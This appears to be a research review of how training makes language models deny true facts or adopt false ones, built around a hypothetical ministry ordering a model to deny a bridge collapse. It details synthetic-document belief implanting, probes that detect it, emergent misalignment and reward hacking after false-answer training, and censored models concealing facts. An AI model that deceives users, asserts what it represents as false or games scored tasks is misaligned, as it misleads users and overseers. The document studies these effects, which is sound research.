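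Before training, the probe and the multiple-choice probabilities both separated wrong answers from the truth more clearly the more wrong the answers were. After training, the two measures disagreed. The model's written answers were about as wrong as its training data, but it still gave true answers higher probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The probe, however, was less able to distinguish true answers from answers as wrong as those in the training data, and this effect was larger when the training answers were more wrong. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement "internal inconsistency".

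The multiple-choice result is hard to explain if training erased the true answers. But it is less surprising than it looks, because the model had learned a general habit of answering wrongly and training had never targeted the particular facts in the new test questions. A list of lettered options also looks unlike the training conversations, so it may not have triggered the habit. The probe's lower score could mean either that the model now represents the falsehoods as closer to true, or that training turned the truth direction away from the one the probe measures.

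An established way to look for such gaps is to compare a model's claims with the probabilities it assigns to multiple-choice answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) did this with an AI assistant in a simulated marketplace and reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard form of post-training, can make assistants more likely to disregard the truth in their claims.

### Misbehaviour on unrelated subjects

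The wrong answers also changed how the model behaved elsewhere. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully on unrelated prompts. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount the original case in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers trained GPT-4o only to write insecure code, and it went on to suggest violence as a way to make quick money and to advocate eradicating humanity.

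Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training on wrong answers that are harmless in themselves, such as an incorrect cooking time or sum, could have an effect similar to training on insecure code. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to more than 60% after training on the worst. In all four domains, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became. The correlations exceeded 0.8 in absolute value on questions from the original emergent-misalignment study and 0.7 on a second set associated with the UK AI Security Institute. Each correlation is based on few data points because there were only five levels of wrongness per domain, but the pattern also appeared in a smaller Qwen model and in Google's Gemma-4-31B.

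Scores on a general knowledge test barely fell, so lost ability doesn't explain the change. The researchers also measured how the model's activations had shifted along eight persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to character traits. On neutral questions, the activations had moved furthest towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and they moved further after training on more absurd answers.

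### One false fact at a time

The second half of the study comes closer to the case of a ministry that wants a model to deny one bridge collapse without giving wrong answers in general. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues drew up 20 candidate facts and used a truth probe to keep the 12 that the untrained model clearly held. These included the result of the Brexit referendum and which ocean is largest. The rejected facts were events from after the model's training cutoff, so it had no belief about them to overturn.

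For each fact, they wrote 120 questions that did not presuppose either version of events. In the Brexit case, the false version was that Remain had won by 52% to 48%. Some of the Brexit questions asked about the referendum directly, while others, such as a request to plan a weekend in Paris for someone living in London, only touched on it. A model then answered the questions after being either simply told to assert the falsehood (the "instructed-false" version) or given a description of a world in which it was true (the "immersive-false" version). A third set of answers gave the true outcome.

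Suppose that before training, the Brexit result scores 3 and a Remain victory scores 1, with a spread of 0.5. The gap between them is 4 times the spread. If training moves the scores to 2 and 1.5, the surviving belief is 1, and the truth still scores higher. If training moves them to 1 and 1.5, the surviving belief is −1, and the falsehood scores higher.

Among the models trained on instructed-false answers, those with more surviving belief were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on the first set of questions and 0.77 on the second. The 0.96 figure probably excludes Pluto, which was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict, because the same figure appears in a later comparison that explicitly excludes Pluto.

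The immersive-false answers, which lowered surviving belief further, also produced less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. Even when surviving belief was the same, misalignment rose more slowly under the immersive framing. The framing made the most difference for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost none for Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. If this pattern holds more widely, framing matters most for textbook facts that pretraining text repeats constantly.

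The content of the training data did not reveal which dataset would cause more misalignment. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false-fact dataset, and a language model acting as judge flagged at most 1.25%, although both flagged more than 75% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Persona vectors detected the falsehood in both datasets but did not predict which would cause more misalignment.

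### Whether the surviving truth causes the misalignment

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a model becomes misaligned because it asserts something it does not represent as true. Their data show that the two occur together, but there could be other causes. They measured surviving belief and misalignment after the same training, and both could depend on how firmly the model held the fact before training. The instructed-false answers also came from a model told to deceive, and may carry traces of that instruction regardless of what the trained model believes. A classifier using only word counts correctly identified an answer's framing 89% of the time, though this fell to 60% on a fact it had not seen. The instructed-false data also scored higher for sycophancy on all seven facts that the researchers checked individually.

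Training the model on false answers it is instructed to give about an event after its cutoff could help show whether misalignment comes from the answers themselves or from a conflict with what the model knows. The model would have no true belief about the event to preserve, so if it still became misaligned, the answers would be the cause. The researchers list such events among the cases they have not tested.

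Disbelief is also hard to separate from surprise, because the model would have been unlikely to write an absurd answer. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the source of the trivia questions, varied surprise by collecting lies from five models and ranking the lies by how improbable each was to the model being trained. Less probable lies produced more conditional misalignment, which is misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Since every answer was obviously false, falsehood alone cannot explain the difference.

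Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose an explanation that doesn't involve belief. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained model's answers tended to be more "evil" when the test question was closer to the training data in the original model's internal space, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that many comparisons between datasets overlook simpler influences such as the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), subtly incorrect advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than cartoonishly incorrect advice did, the opposite of what the disbelief account predicts. However, bad advice can do harm whether or not it sounds plausible, so that result does not necessarily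 apply to harmless falsehoods.

The misalignment percentages also warrant caution. According to Domingues and colleagues, they depend on the questions, the judging model and the thresholds, and two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle and highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The comparison between framings is more reliable than the percentages themselves, because both framings were tested with the same questions and judges.

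All the training in *Knowingly Wrong* used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training that changes every weight might erase more of what a model knows. The models came from only two families, Qwen and Gemma. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also name censorship as a separate case still to study, because it teaches a model to deflect a question rather than contradict a fact.

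### Models that play someone who was wrong

People can also get a model to assert falsehoods by having it play a character who believed them. Sturgeon and colleagues used ten historical figures and five invented types from past eras. For each, they paired false claims the person would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that a luminiferous aether carries light, with false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. If the probe's score rises only for the claims the person would have accepted, the model has not simply become worse at telling true from false.

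They trained models to take on the characters at several depths. The lightest form, persona fine-tuning, used 300 questions and answers in the character's voice. A deeper form, which they call character training, started from a short description of the character's outlook. It first taught the model to prefer answers that fit the description over its own usual ones, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they also made emergently misaligned models by training them on bad medical advice.

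The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Shifts on the truth probe are fractions of the distance from the average false statement to the average true one. To test whether the model would defend a claim, the researchers had it assert the claim and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Training | Shift on truth probe | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
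|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning is the closest of these to simple denial training, and it barely changed the representation. The model did take on the persona, identifying itself as the character in 98% of its answers to questions about who it was. But when challenged, it usually gave up the character's false beliefs, often while staying in character, whereas 65% of the time it defended claims that are true today and that the character would also have accepted.

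The shift for character training depends on where one measures it. At a later layer, and relative to the matched falsehoods, it was +0.201. In Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model, the three methods ranked in the same order on the probe, with shifts of +0.04, +0.089 and +0.15.

The bridge case involves denying a truth, but most of these measurements concern affirming falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested truths that the character would have rejected, such as the Earth orbiting the Sun for Aristotle. Character training made Llama deny such truths 37.5 percentage points more often, and a probe fitted to the trained model scored them lower. The original probe did not confirm the drop. Because the truth direction had turned by about 66 degrees on average (a cosine of 0.40), the original probe is unreliable here, but that also leaves the new probe's result without independent support. Prompting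 and persona fine-tuning produced no clear drop. The study's evidence that training can make a model represent a truth as less true is therefore weaker than its evidence that training can make a model represent a falsehood as more true.

The emergent misalignment figures do not measure the effect of learning a particular false claim, because the training data was medical advice and did not teach the historical claims behind the +0.28 shift. That shift is an average over denials of historical atrocities and endorsements of the people who committed them, while the other two percentages cover 13 categories. The scores of ordinary factual statements hardly moved. Characters trained on the same number of examples as the misaligned models still shifted less, so training on more examples does not explain the gap between them.

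The misaligned Llama also defended its falsehoods more often than true statements (56% against 35%), whereas ordinary models do the reverse. Its probe scores may reflect something other than belief, however. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted the probe to plain facts and then applied it to morally charged claims, and they acknowledge that it could be tracking coherence or likelihood. In the persona experiments, probe scores and behaviour did agree to some extent on individual claims. The model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

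### A probe that recognises the training

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. The "honest" version was trained on correct answers and the "dishonest" version on plausible wrong answers to the same questions. A probe separated the two versions' activations with an AUROC of 1.000 in four of the models and 0.9997 in the fifth. Probes fitted to one set of questions also worked on school and university exam questions.

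The probe experiment did not test whether the truth remains readable inside a model that always answers wrongly. The probe's two classes were activations from two different networks, so it could succeed by distinguishing the networks. Testing for readable truth would require a probe that separates true statements from false ones using only activations from the consistently wrong model.

Zolfaghari ran a control with two versions of a model trained on random data unrelated to honesty. These were also separable, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, so any fine-tuning seems to leave a detectable trace. The direction of this trace overlapped little with the "dishonesty" direction, which suggests that the probe detects more than retraining. But when the questions were paraphrased, the probe's score fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to chance. Adding the dishonesty direction to the honest models'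 activations did not reliably make them answer wrongly, and larger additions often turned their output into repetitive nonsense.

The scores from the original models, before any of this training, are more relevant. Both sets of activations came from the same network, so the probe could use only the differences between correct and incorrect text, and its best scores were between 0.73 and 0.84. The later rise to almost 1 may be due in good part to the use of a second network. Zolfaghari says that the study does not test whether a model tracks the truth internally. The study therefore shows that training on wrong answers detectably changes a model's activations, but not whether the model still represents the right answers.

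Other experiments have addressed that question more directly, but on a small scale. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compared GPT-2 models that gave the same wrong answers and found a different internal trace in those that had also learned the right ones. The comparison used only 25 training facts. Jayabahu's probes recovered the secret value from models trained to misreport it, but the prompt had supplied that value, so the models did not have to retain it in their weights.

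### What each kind of denial may cost

These results suggest a trade-off for the developer of Model A. If the training data simply has the model deny the collapse, its internal record of the collapse is more likely to survive, but the model may learn to assert what it represents as false and carry this dishonesty into other subjects. Training on an alternative history removes much of the conflict between what the model asserts and what it represents, but does so by making the model rank the collapse below the falsehood internally.

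Training on documents seems to have the same effect. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in an ordinary model's internal states when it processed a false claim, but not in those of a model trained on documents asserting that claim. Training on documents may also harm the model's character less, whatever the model believes. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably misalign models, while question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did.

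Model A might retain its record of the collapse while its records of other events, which nobody ordered it to deny, become less accurate. This could happen if bare denial makes a model broadly misaligned and broad misalignment moves denials of historical atrocities towards the true end of the scale. Nobody appears to have traced both steps in a single model. The shift that Sturgeon and colleagues measured came from bad medical advice, and a falsehood about a bridge might not have the same effect.

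The trade-off also affects which version of Model A a developer would release. Tests for dishonest or harmful behaviour would tend to favour the version trained on the alternative history, because it misbehaves less. In that version, the truth probe would probably rank the claim that the bridge is standing above the claim that it collapsed.

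## When does a falsehood replace the truth inside a model?

A truth probe that scores "the Ostrey Bridge is standing" above "the bridge collapsed" shows that Model A favours the false account, but not that the false account has replaced the true one. For that, Model A would also have to reason from the false account, keep to it when challenged and represent it the way it represents ordinary facts, and the true account would have to be unrecoverable. Researchers have tested in some detail whether models adopt a false account, but they know much less about whether the true one disappears. Their experiments again cover only Model A, and none builds a successor.

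### Writing the false world

In synthetic document fine-tuning, the developer first describes a world in which the false claim is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues call this description a "universe context" in *Believe It or Not* (2025). It is several paragraphs long and, like the alternative history of the bridge, also accounts for the related facts.

A language model then lists the kinds of document that would exist in such a world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposes ideas for documents of each kind, writes them, then criticises and revises each one. Sutradhar and Roger vary the documents' register and length, and whether they state the claim outright or mention it only in passing. Their final edit removes any allusion to the true fact.

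Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Writing them cost about $80. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and began every synthetic document with a short marker that the model received as input but was not trained to predict. Without these two steps, the trained model tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations. They used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training, to predict the text of the whole collection.

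They did this for 24 false facts, one at a time, in four classes.

| Class | Example of a false fact | What the model had to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing it had read |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV league in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
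| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |

Denying the bridge collapse contradicts news reports but not general knowledge, so it resembles the claim about Dustin Johnson. For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also tried two methods that take less compute. One was a system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the conversation. Claude wrote 20 of these to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. The other method was AlphaEdit, which directly rewrites individual associations in the weights.

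### Using the falsehood and defending it

One of the 24 facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether a model would use this claim rather than just repeat it, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth. Models trained on documents usually gave answers that matched the false claim, except on egregious facts, and so did prompted models, but edited models mostly did not. Although all the documents were in English, the trained models gave the false answer just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

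Whether a model uses a false fact depends on how it was trained. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that models often recalled an implanted fact when asked but ignored it while carrying out a task. Models used the facts more when the researchers dropped the marker and, in some experiments, the ordinary web pages. Documents closer to the intended task also helped. If Model A were trained on false news stories, it might therefore deny the collapse in conversation but still plan a 2020 delivery route around the missing bridge.

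The methods differed most when the researchers challenged the false beliefs. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text built on the falsehood, and had a second model argue with it over several turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false claim. Models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model with details from the universe context, though they were less consistent on egregious falsehoods. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

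Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false and true answers in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. In one trace it stated that 350°F is the common advice for baking cakes, then settled on 450°F, so it could still retrieve the true temperature but no longer chose it.

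### Probes that look for a difference

Slocum and colleagues fitted a standard truth probe to 200 true and false answers about general knowledge, then applied it to the facts they had tried to implant. They counted a fact as implanted only when the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. By this measure, documents implanted most facts outside the egregious class.

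Prompting models with the false claims also inverted their scores on a standard probe, even though the models dropped those claims under pressure. So an inverted score does not show that a belief will survive a challenge. This limits what we can conclude from the negative surviving belief in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' models, although those models were tested without a prompt containing the falsehood.

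An adversarial probe is stricter because its training data includes implanted falsehoods labelled as false. Suppose a model has two activations, with ordinary truths at (2, 1), ordinary falsehoods at (−2, 1) and implanted falsehoods at (2, −1). A standard probe is trained on only the first two groups, which differ only in the first number, so it classifies the implanted falsehoods as true. An adversarial probe is trained on all three groups and can use both numbers. For instance, the score x + y − 2 is 1 for truths, −3 for ordinary falsehoods and −1 for implanted ones. If the implanted falsehoods were also at (2, 1), no probe could distinguish them from truths.

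For this test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. The implanted truths stopped the probe from succeeding merely by recognising recent training. The researchers fitted each probe to 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, so it had to find a difference that held across subjects. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The falsehoods they missed had become linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, meaning that no single direction in the activations separated the two.

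Only the results for the three earlier events are good evidence of replacement, since the model had no true account of the later ones to lose. Three facts in one small model are limited evidence. The result also concerns only the false statement, so it does not show that the model had lost the true account.

A successful adversarial probe also doesn't prove disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe had picked up features related to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have been detecting their style. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which tests five of these false facts, notes that measures to reduce the traces of such training also affect how strongly the model holds the fact. Anyone with copies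 of Model A from before and after the ministry's order might use such traces to discover which subject the order had altered.

### Old and new answers accepted together

A model can give a new answer to a question and still recognise the old one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested the two abilities separately. They wrote 150 invented facts, such as the name of the drug that cures a made-up disease, and trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. Unlike Slocum and colleagues, they adjusted all of the weights. They tested generation with questions such as "What is the cure?" and verification by asking whether a given drug was the cure, scored as

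accuracy = ½ × (share of correct answers accepted) + ½ × (share of wrong answers rejected).

The models learned to verify a fact before they could generate it, and the usual training measure, how well a model predicts the text, did not reveal this gap. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the earlier ones fell sharply. Their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and for facts the models had been trained on for longer. Similarly, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could often recognise real share prices and basketball scores that get little coverage on the web without being able to produce them.

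Davidson and colleagues then rewrote every training sentence to give a different answer, such as a different drug, and continued training. The models soon produced only the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the old and the new, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. If the old answer now counts as wrong, a model that accepts both scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, the same as one that guesses at random, so the combined score does not show what the model remembers.

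If the text in Model A's new training says only that the bridge closed for a planned replacement, the model may stop mentioning a collapse but still answer yes when asked whether there was one. An auditor who asked only open questions would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the fact. Davidson and colleagues warn that such gaps between what a model recognises and what it writes could compound as models write more of the training text for later models, but they did not test this by training a second generation.

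A flat denial may close this route. Davidson and colleagues suggest that models accepted both answers because no training text said the old one was wrong, and denial training supplies such text. The facts in their study were also isolated and newly learned, with no related facts like the inquiry, the memorial and the ferry.

### Errors in connected facts

If a false account replaces a true one inside a model, the model's answers about anything that depends on that account should change too. Someone who believes a bridge never fell, for example, should also expect no inquiry into its collapse. But training on a falsehood can make a model wrong about related facts without making its answers consistent.

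Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, traced such errors through FactProp, a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. Two facts are one step apart if they share a person, place or other entity. The researchers trained four models on false answers, such as Lyon for the capital of France, and computed

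flip rate = (facts that became wrong) ÷ (facts the model had answered correctly before).

In Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate was 94% one step away from the false fact and still 75% five steps away. Popular facts, whose answers many other facts also point to, were the most likely to flip. Changing a popular fact also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, though the pattern was noisy in three of the four models. Similar names did not explain the errors, because pairs with very similar names made up less than 1% of the total.

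Connections between facts cannot fully explain such high rates five steps away. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on 100 false facts at once, it got 90% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, even though they were about entities that did not appear in those facts. The training may have given it a general habit of answering wrongly. Because they measured only answers, some of the flipped facts may also have remained intact inside the model, as in the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues described.

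*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* instead used a truth probe to test whether related beliefs moved in the direction the falsehood implies. The study trained Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on documents for three egregious falsehoods, one of them about cake baking. In the smaller model, the probe's score for the cake claim rose by 0.53 and its average score for related statements rose by 0.27. In the larger model, the claim's score rose by 0.38, but the average for related statements hardly changed (−0.02). Scores for related statements rose in both models, by 0.10 and 0.16, when the falsehood was that the results of sums depend on where you do them.

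The same study found that ordinary true and false statements became harder to tell apart. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between their average probe scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral conversations didn't change the gap, but training on a set of mathematics problems lowered it to 0.75, so false content may not have been the only cause.

Sutradhar and Roger found another side effect in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training on documents stating a single false fact, the model became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river, but its scores on standard ability tests did not fall. Model A might also become less reliable about what exists after learning the alternative history, yet still pass the usual tests.

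Model size had no consistent effect on this kind of damage. In FactProp, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, was damaged least. In the probe study, the smaller model was less precise, as its scores for unrelated statements also moved. The two studies used different training data and measures, and neither result is strong evidence about today's largest models.

### Documents that repeat a claim in order to deny it

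A ministry might describe reports of the collapse in order to call them false, and an archive might reprint the ministry's history with a warning that it is false. A model trained on either text could learn the account, the claim that it is false, or both.

Slocum and colleagues tested the archive's case. They put a disclaimer at the top of every synthetic document stating that it had been created to give language models a false belief, and in another version they also listed the specific claims that were false. Either way, the models came to believe the egregious falsehoods less, but their belief in the more plausible ones barely changed. A label calling the text a fake from "Makebelievistan" did no better. The models easily recognised the documents as false when asked, but they evidently did not apply that judgement while learning from them.

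A likely reason is that a disclaimer takes up only a few dozen tokens, and storing the false account's details helps the network predict the rest of the document whether or not they are true.

One form of warning did protect the models. Slocum and colleagues trained them on example conversations, each preceded by an instruction that called the account false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the models stopped giving the false account. The same kind of instruction helped less at the top of documents. The researchers suggest that training on the conversations changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. If the ministry's training conversations all carried such an instruction, Model A might deny the collapse only when the instruction was present.

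These experiments put the warning outside the account itself. A sentence such as "the bridge did not collapse" contains its own denial, and models can process this kind of negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found evidence of two competing mechanisms for doing so in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But that paper studied how models process negated sentences in their input, and processing them correctly doesn't guarantee that a model trained on thousands of them would learn the denial.

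A long rebuttal that retells the newspaper story might therefore teach Model A about the collapse, because the story is plausible and the rebuttal only labels it false. Short denials with no details would be less likely to do so. An archive that reprints the false history in full could likewise help to spread it. No experiment described here tested official rebuttals of a true event, so this is a prediction.

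### What favours replacement

The false account's prior plausibility best predicted whether training on documents would implant it. Before training, Slocum and colleagues gave the model a choice between the true and false versions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. Across the 24 facts, that probability explained close to 60% of the variation on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility were less predictive.

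Because the two versions competed in that choice, a high probability for the false one could mean that it was believable or that the model barely knew the true one, and the study cannot separate these explanations. Its results still suggest that a model's knowledge of a little-reported bridge collapse would be easier to displace than its knowledge of an event covered in many textbooks. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that beliefs with extreme scores moved the most, which seems to suggest the opposite. But that finding concerned statements related to the implanted claim, and a score near 0 or 1 has little room to move except towards the middle.

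Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context, stated it vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent and direct strengthened the model's belief considerably, while making them look realistic did much less. It made no difference whether the claims were attributed to well-known institutions, invented ones or none. This suggests that the ministry would not need respected newspapers to print its account, as long as all the documents were consistent.

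Models applied the falsehood more widely when the documents were more varied. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, drawing them from more distinct prompts hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on tests that required the model to apply the claim elsewhere. Paraphrases of a single press release might therefore teach Model A to deny the collapse without changing how it reasons about the ferry. Models usually adopted the false account after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though egregiously false claims needed more. Nobody mixed in new documents giving the true version, which continued reporting on the bridge would supply.

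Slocum and colleagues tested models of 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that belief in six implanted facts stayed level or grew stronger with model size. They had developed their implanting method on a 70-billion-parameter model, so it may have worked better on similar models.

Even a falsehood that passes all of these tests may leave older associations in place. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable and useful. The model endorsed this view when questioned directly and in debates. They then trained it on coding problems whose faulty tests rewarded cheating. If the model had linked cheating with good behaviour, learning to cheat should not have made it misbehave elsewhere. But its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55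 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without first seeing the documents.

Documents that linked reward hacking to ethical views the model had not previously associated with it did steer later training as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association more reliably than override an old one. Their case concerns what a model treats as acceptable, and a belief about a bridge collapse may behave differently. But a successor built from Model A's weights would be trained further, and that training could act on associations with the collapse that no test on Model A had detected.

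## Do deployed models that deny facts still know them?

Researchers running a laboratory experiment know what a model represented before they trained it and what they trained it on, but they usually know neither about a deployed model, so they have to work backwards from its denials. Most of this work concerns censored Chinese models with downloadable weights. These models still contain much of the information they deny, at least on well-documented subjects. This evidence again concerns only Model A.

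### What the models refuse and what they get wrong

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI companies to keep their models from producing content that, among other things, harms the nation's image. Companies must also pass a security assessment before offering many of these services to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four models from China and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the others refused at most 2.8% of the time.

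The two groups differed less clearly in how often they gave false answers. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key parts of the correct one. The Chinese models gave such answers 8% to 22% of the time, and the others 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

Such an answer could come from censorship or ignorance. Pan and Xu reasoned that if Chinese-language training text were the main cause, a model should refuse far less often when asked in English. Models did refuse less often in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese models and the others. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. Both results suggest deliberate restriction, though the study is observational, and a developer could filter English training text as well as Chinese.

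Comparisons within a single model avoid some of these problems. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that the overall gap in political refusals across ten models depended on which models they included. But Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about political activity in China than the same request set in a foreign or fictional country. Inability to do the task can't explain that difference. These were requests for help, though, and a model that can draft a petition may not know what happened in 1989.

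### Testing for hidden facts

Casademunt and colleagues built a direct test of what such models know. Their 90 questions cover 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Tibet and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a model without this censorship, answer each question 20 times to establish what a good answer should contain. They split the answers into single facts, had another model check them, and kept those that appeared in at least three answers. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008, the facts included that he had helped write Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms, and that a Czechoslovak document, Charter 77, had inspired it.

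They studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in detail. Their methods included presenting the question in an unusual format, showing the model earlier questions with truthful answers, weakening its tendency to refuse, adjusting its activations, and training it further to be honest in general. They then tried the two most effective prompting methods on three larger models. They left out a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which stated falsehoods much less often than the original.

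Each model answered every question ten times. A fact counted as stated if more of the ten answers gave it correctly than contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true. The table compares ordinary answers with those from whichever method brought out the most facts.

| Model | Facts stated, ordinary → best method | Facts contradicted, ordinary → same method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5% → 73.2% | 43.8% → 20.2% |
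| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% → 85.9% | 22.2% → 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% → 92.0% | 24.8% → 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% → 91.7% | 30.8% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% → 80.5% | 32.2% → 7.2% |

No method removed all the falsehoods. GPT-4.1 mini contradicted 0.8% of the facts in the same test, but it had an advantage because it had supplied those facts.

### Why unrelated training can reveal a fact

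The first row of the table is the most informative because its method, general honesty training, used no examples about the censored subjects. The examples showed an assistant answering truthfully after being told to deceive, or admitting that it had deceived someone earlier.

Suppose Model A denies that the Ostrey Bridge ever fell. A researcher trains it on honest answers about cooking and geography, and it then reports that the bridge collapsed in 2019 and killed 43 people. The new training never mentioned the number 43, so the model had probably stored it already, since a lucky guess is unlikely. If the training had included newspaper reports of the collapse, the answer would not show this, because the model could have learned the number from them.

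Some of the facts are much easier to guess than others. A model that knew nothing about a violent police operation in a Hong Kong metro station in 2019 could still guess that videos of it spread on social media. It would be much less likely to guess that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996. Casademunt and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of fact, so the 73% probably includes some guesses. Testing an otherwise identical model whose pretraining text never covered these subjects would show how many.

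The facts probably did not come from a Western model that wrote the training examples, because the honesty training generally worked better when the censored models wrote the examples themselves.

In the same experiments, training on ordinary chat conversations also made answers more truthful, perhaps because it undid some of the censorship training. Training on DeepSeek's answers to the same chat questions made the model less honest. A developer who builds Model B from Model A's weights might therefore unintentionally weaken or strengthen the denial, depending on the source of the new training text.

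### A censored model as judge of its own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also showed the censored models their own earlier answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether the answers were accurate. Qwen3-32B reached a balanced accuracy of 86.3%, close to the 91.8% that GPT-4.1 mini reached on the same answers. The smaller Qwen model reached 83.2%, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. The test left out answers that mixed truth and falsehood too evenly to label.

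The smaller model's assessments depended heavily on whether the answer was presented as another model's work. When the researchers asked it directly whether its own last response contained inaccuracies, it said yes after 52% of its truthful answers and only 21% of its untruthful ones. The censorship seems to have changed how this model answers questions and defends its answers more than how it assesses a text. Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in models that could recognise a fact but not produce it.

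Evidence from the models' activations tentatively supports the same conclusion. Casademunt and colleagues' probes separated truthful from untruthful answers with a balanced accuracy of 71% in one model and 83% in the other. But the same probes barely beat chance on a general test of truthfulness, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.53, so it is unclear what they detected.

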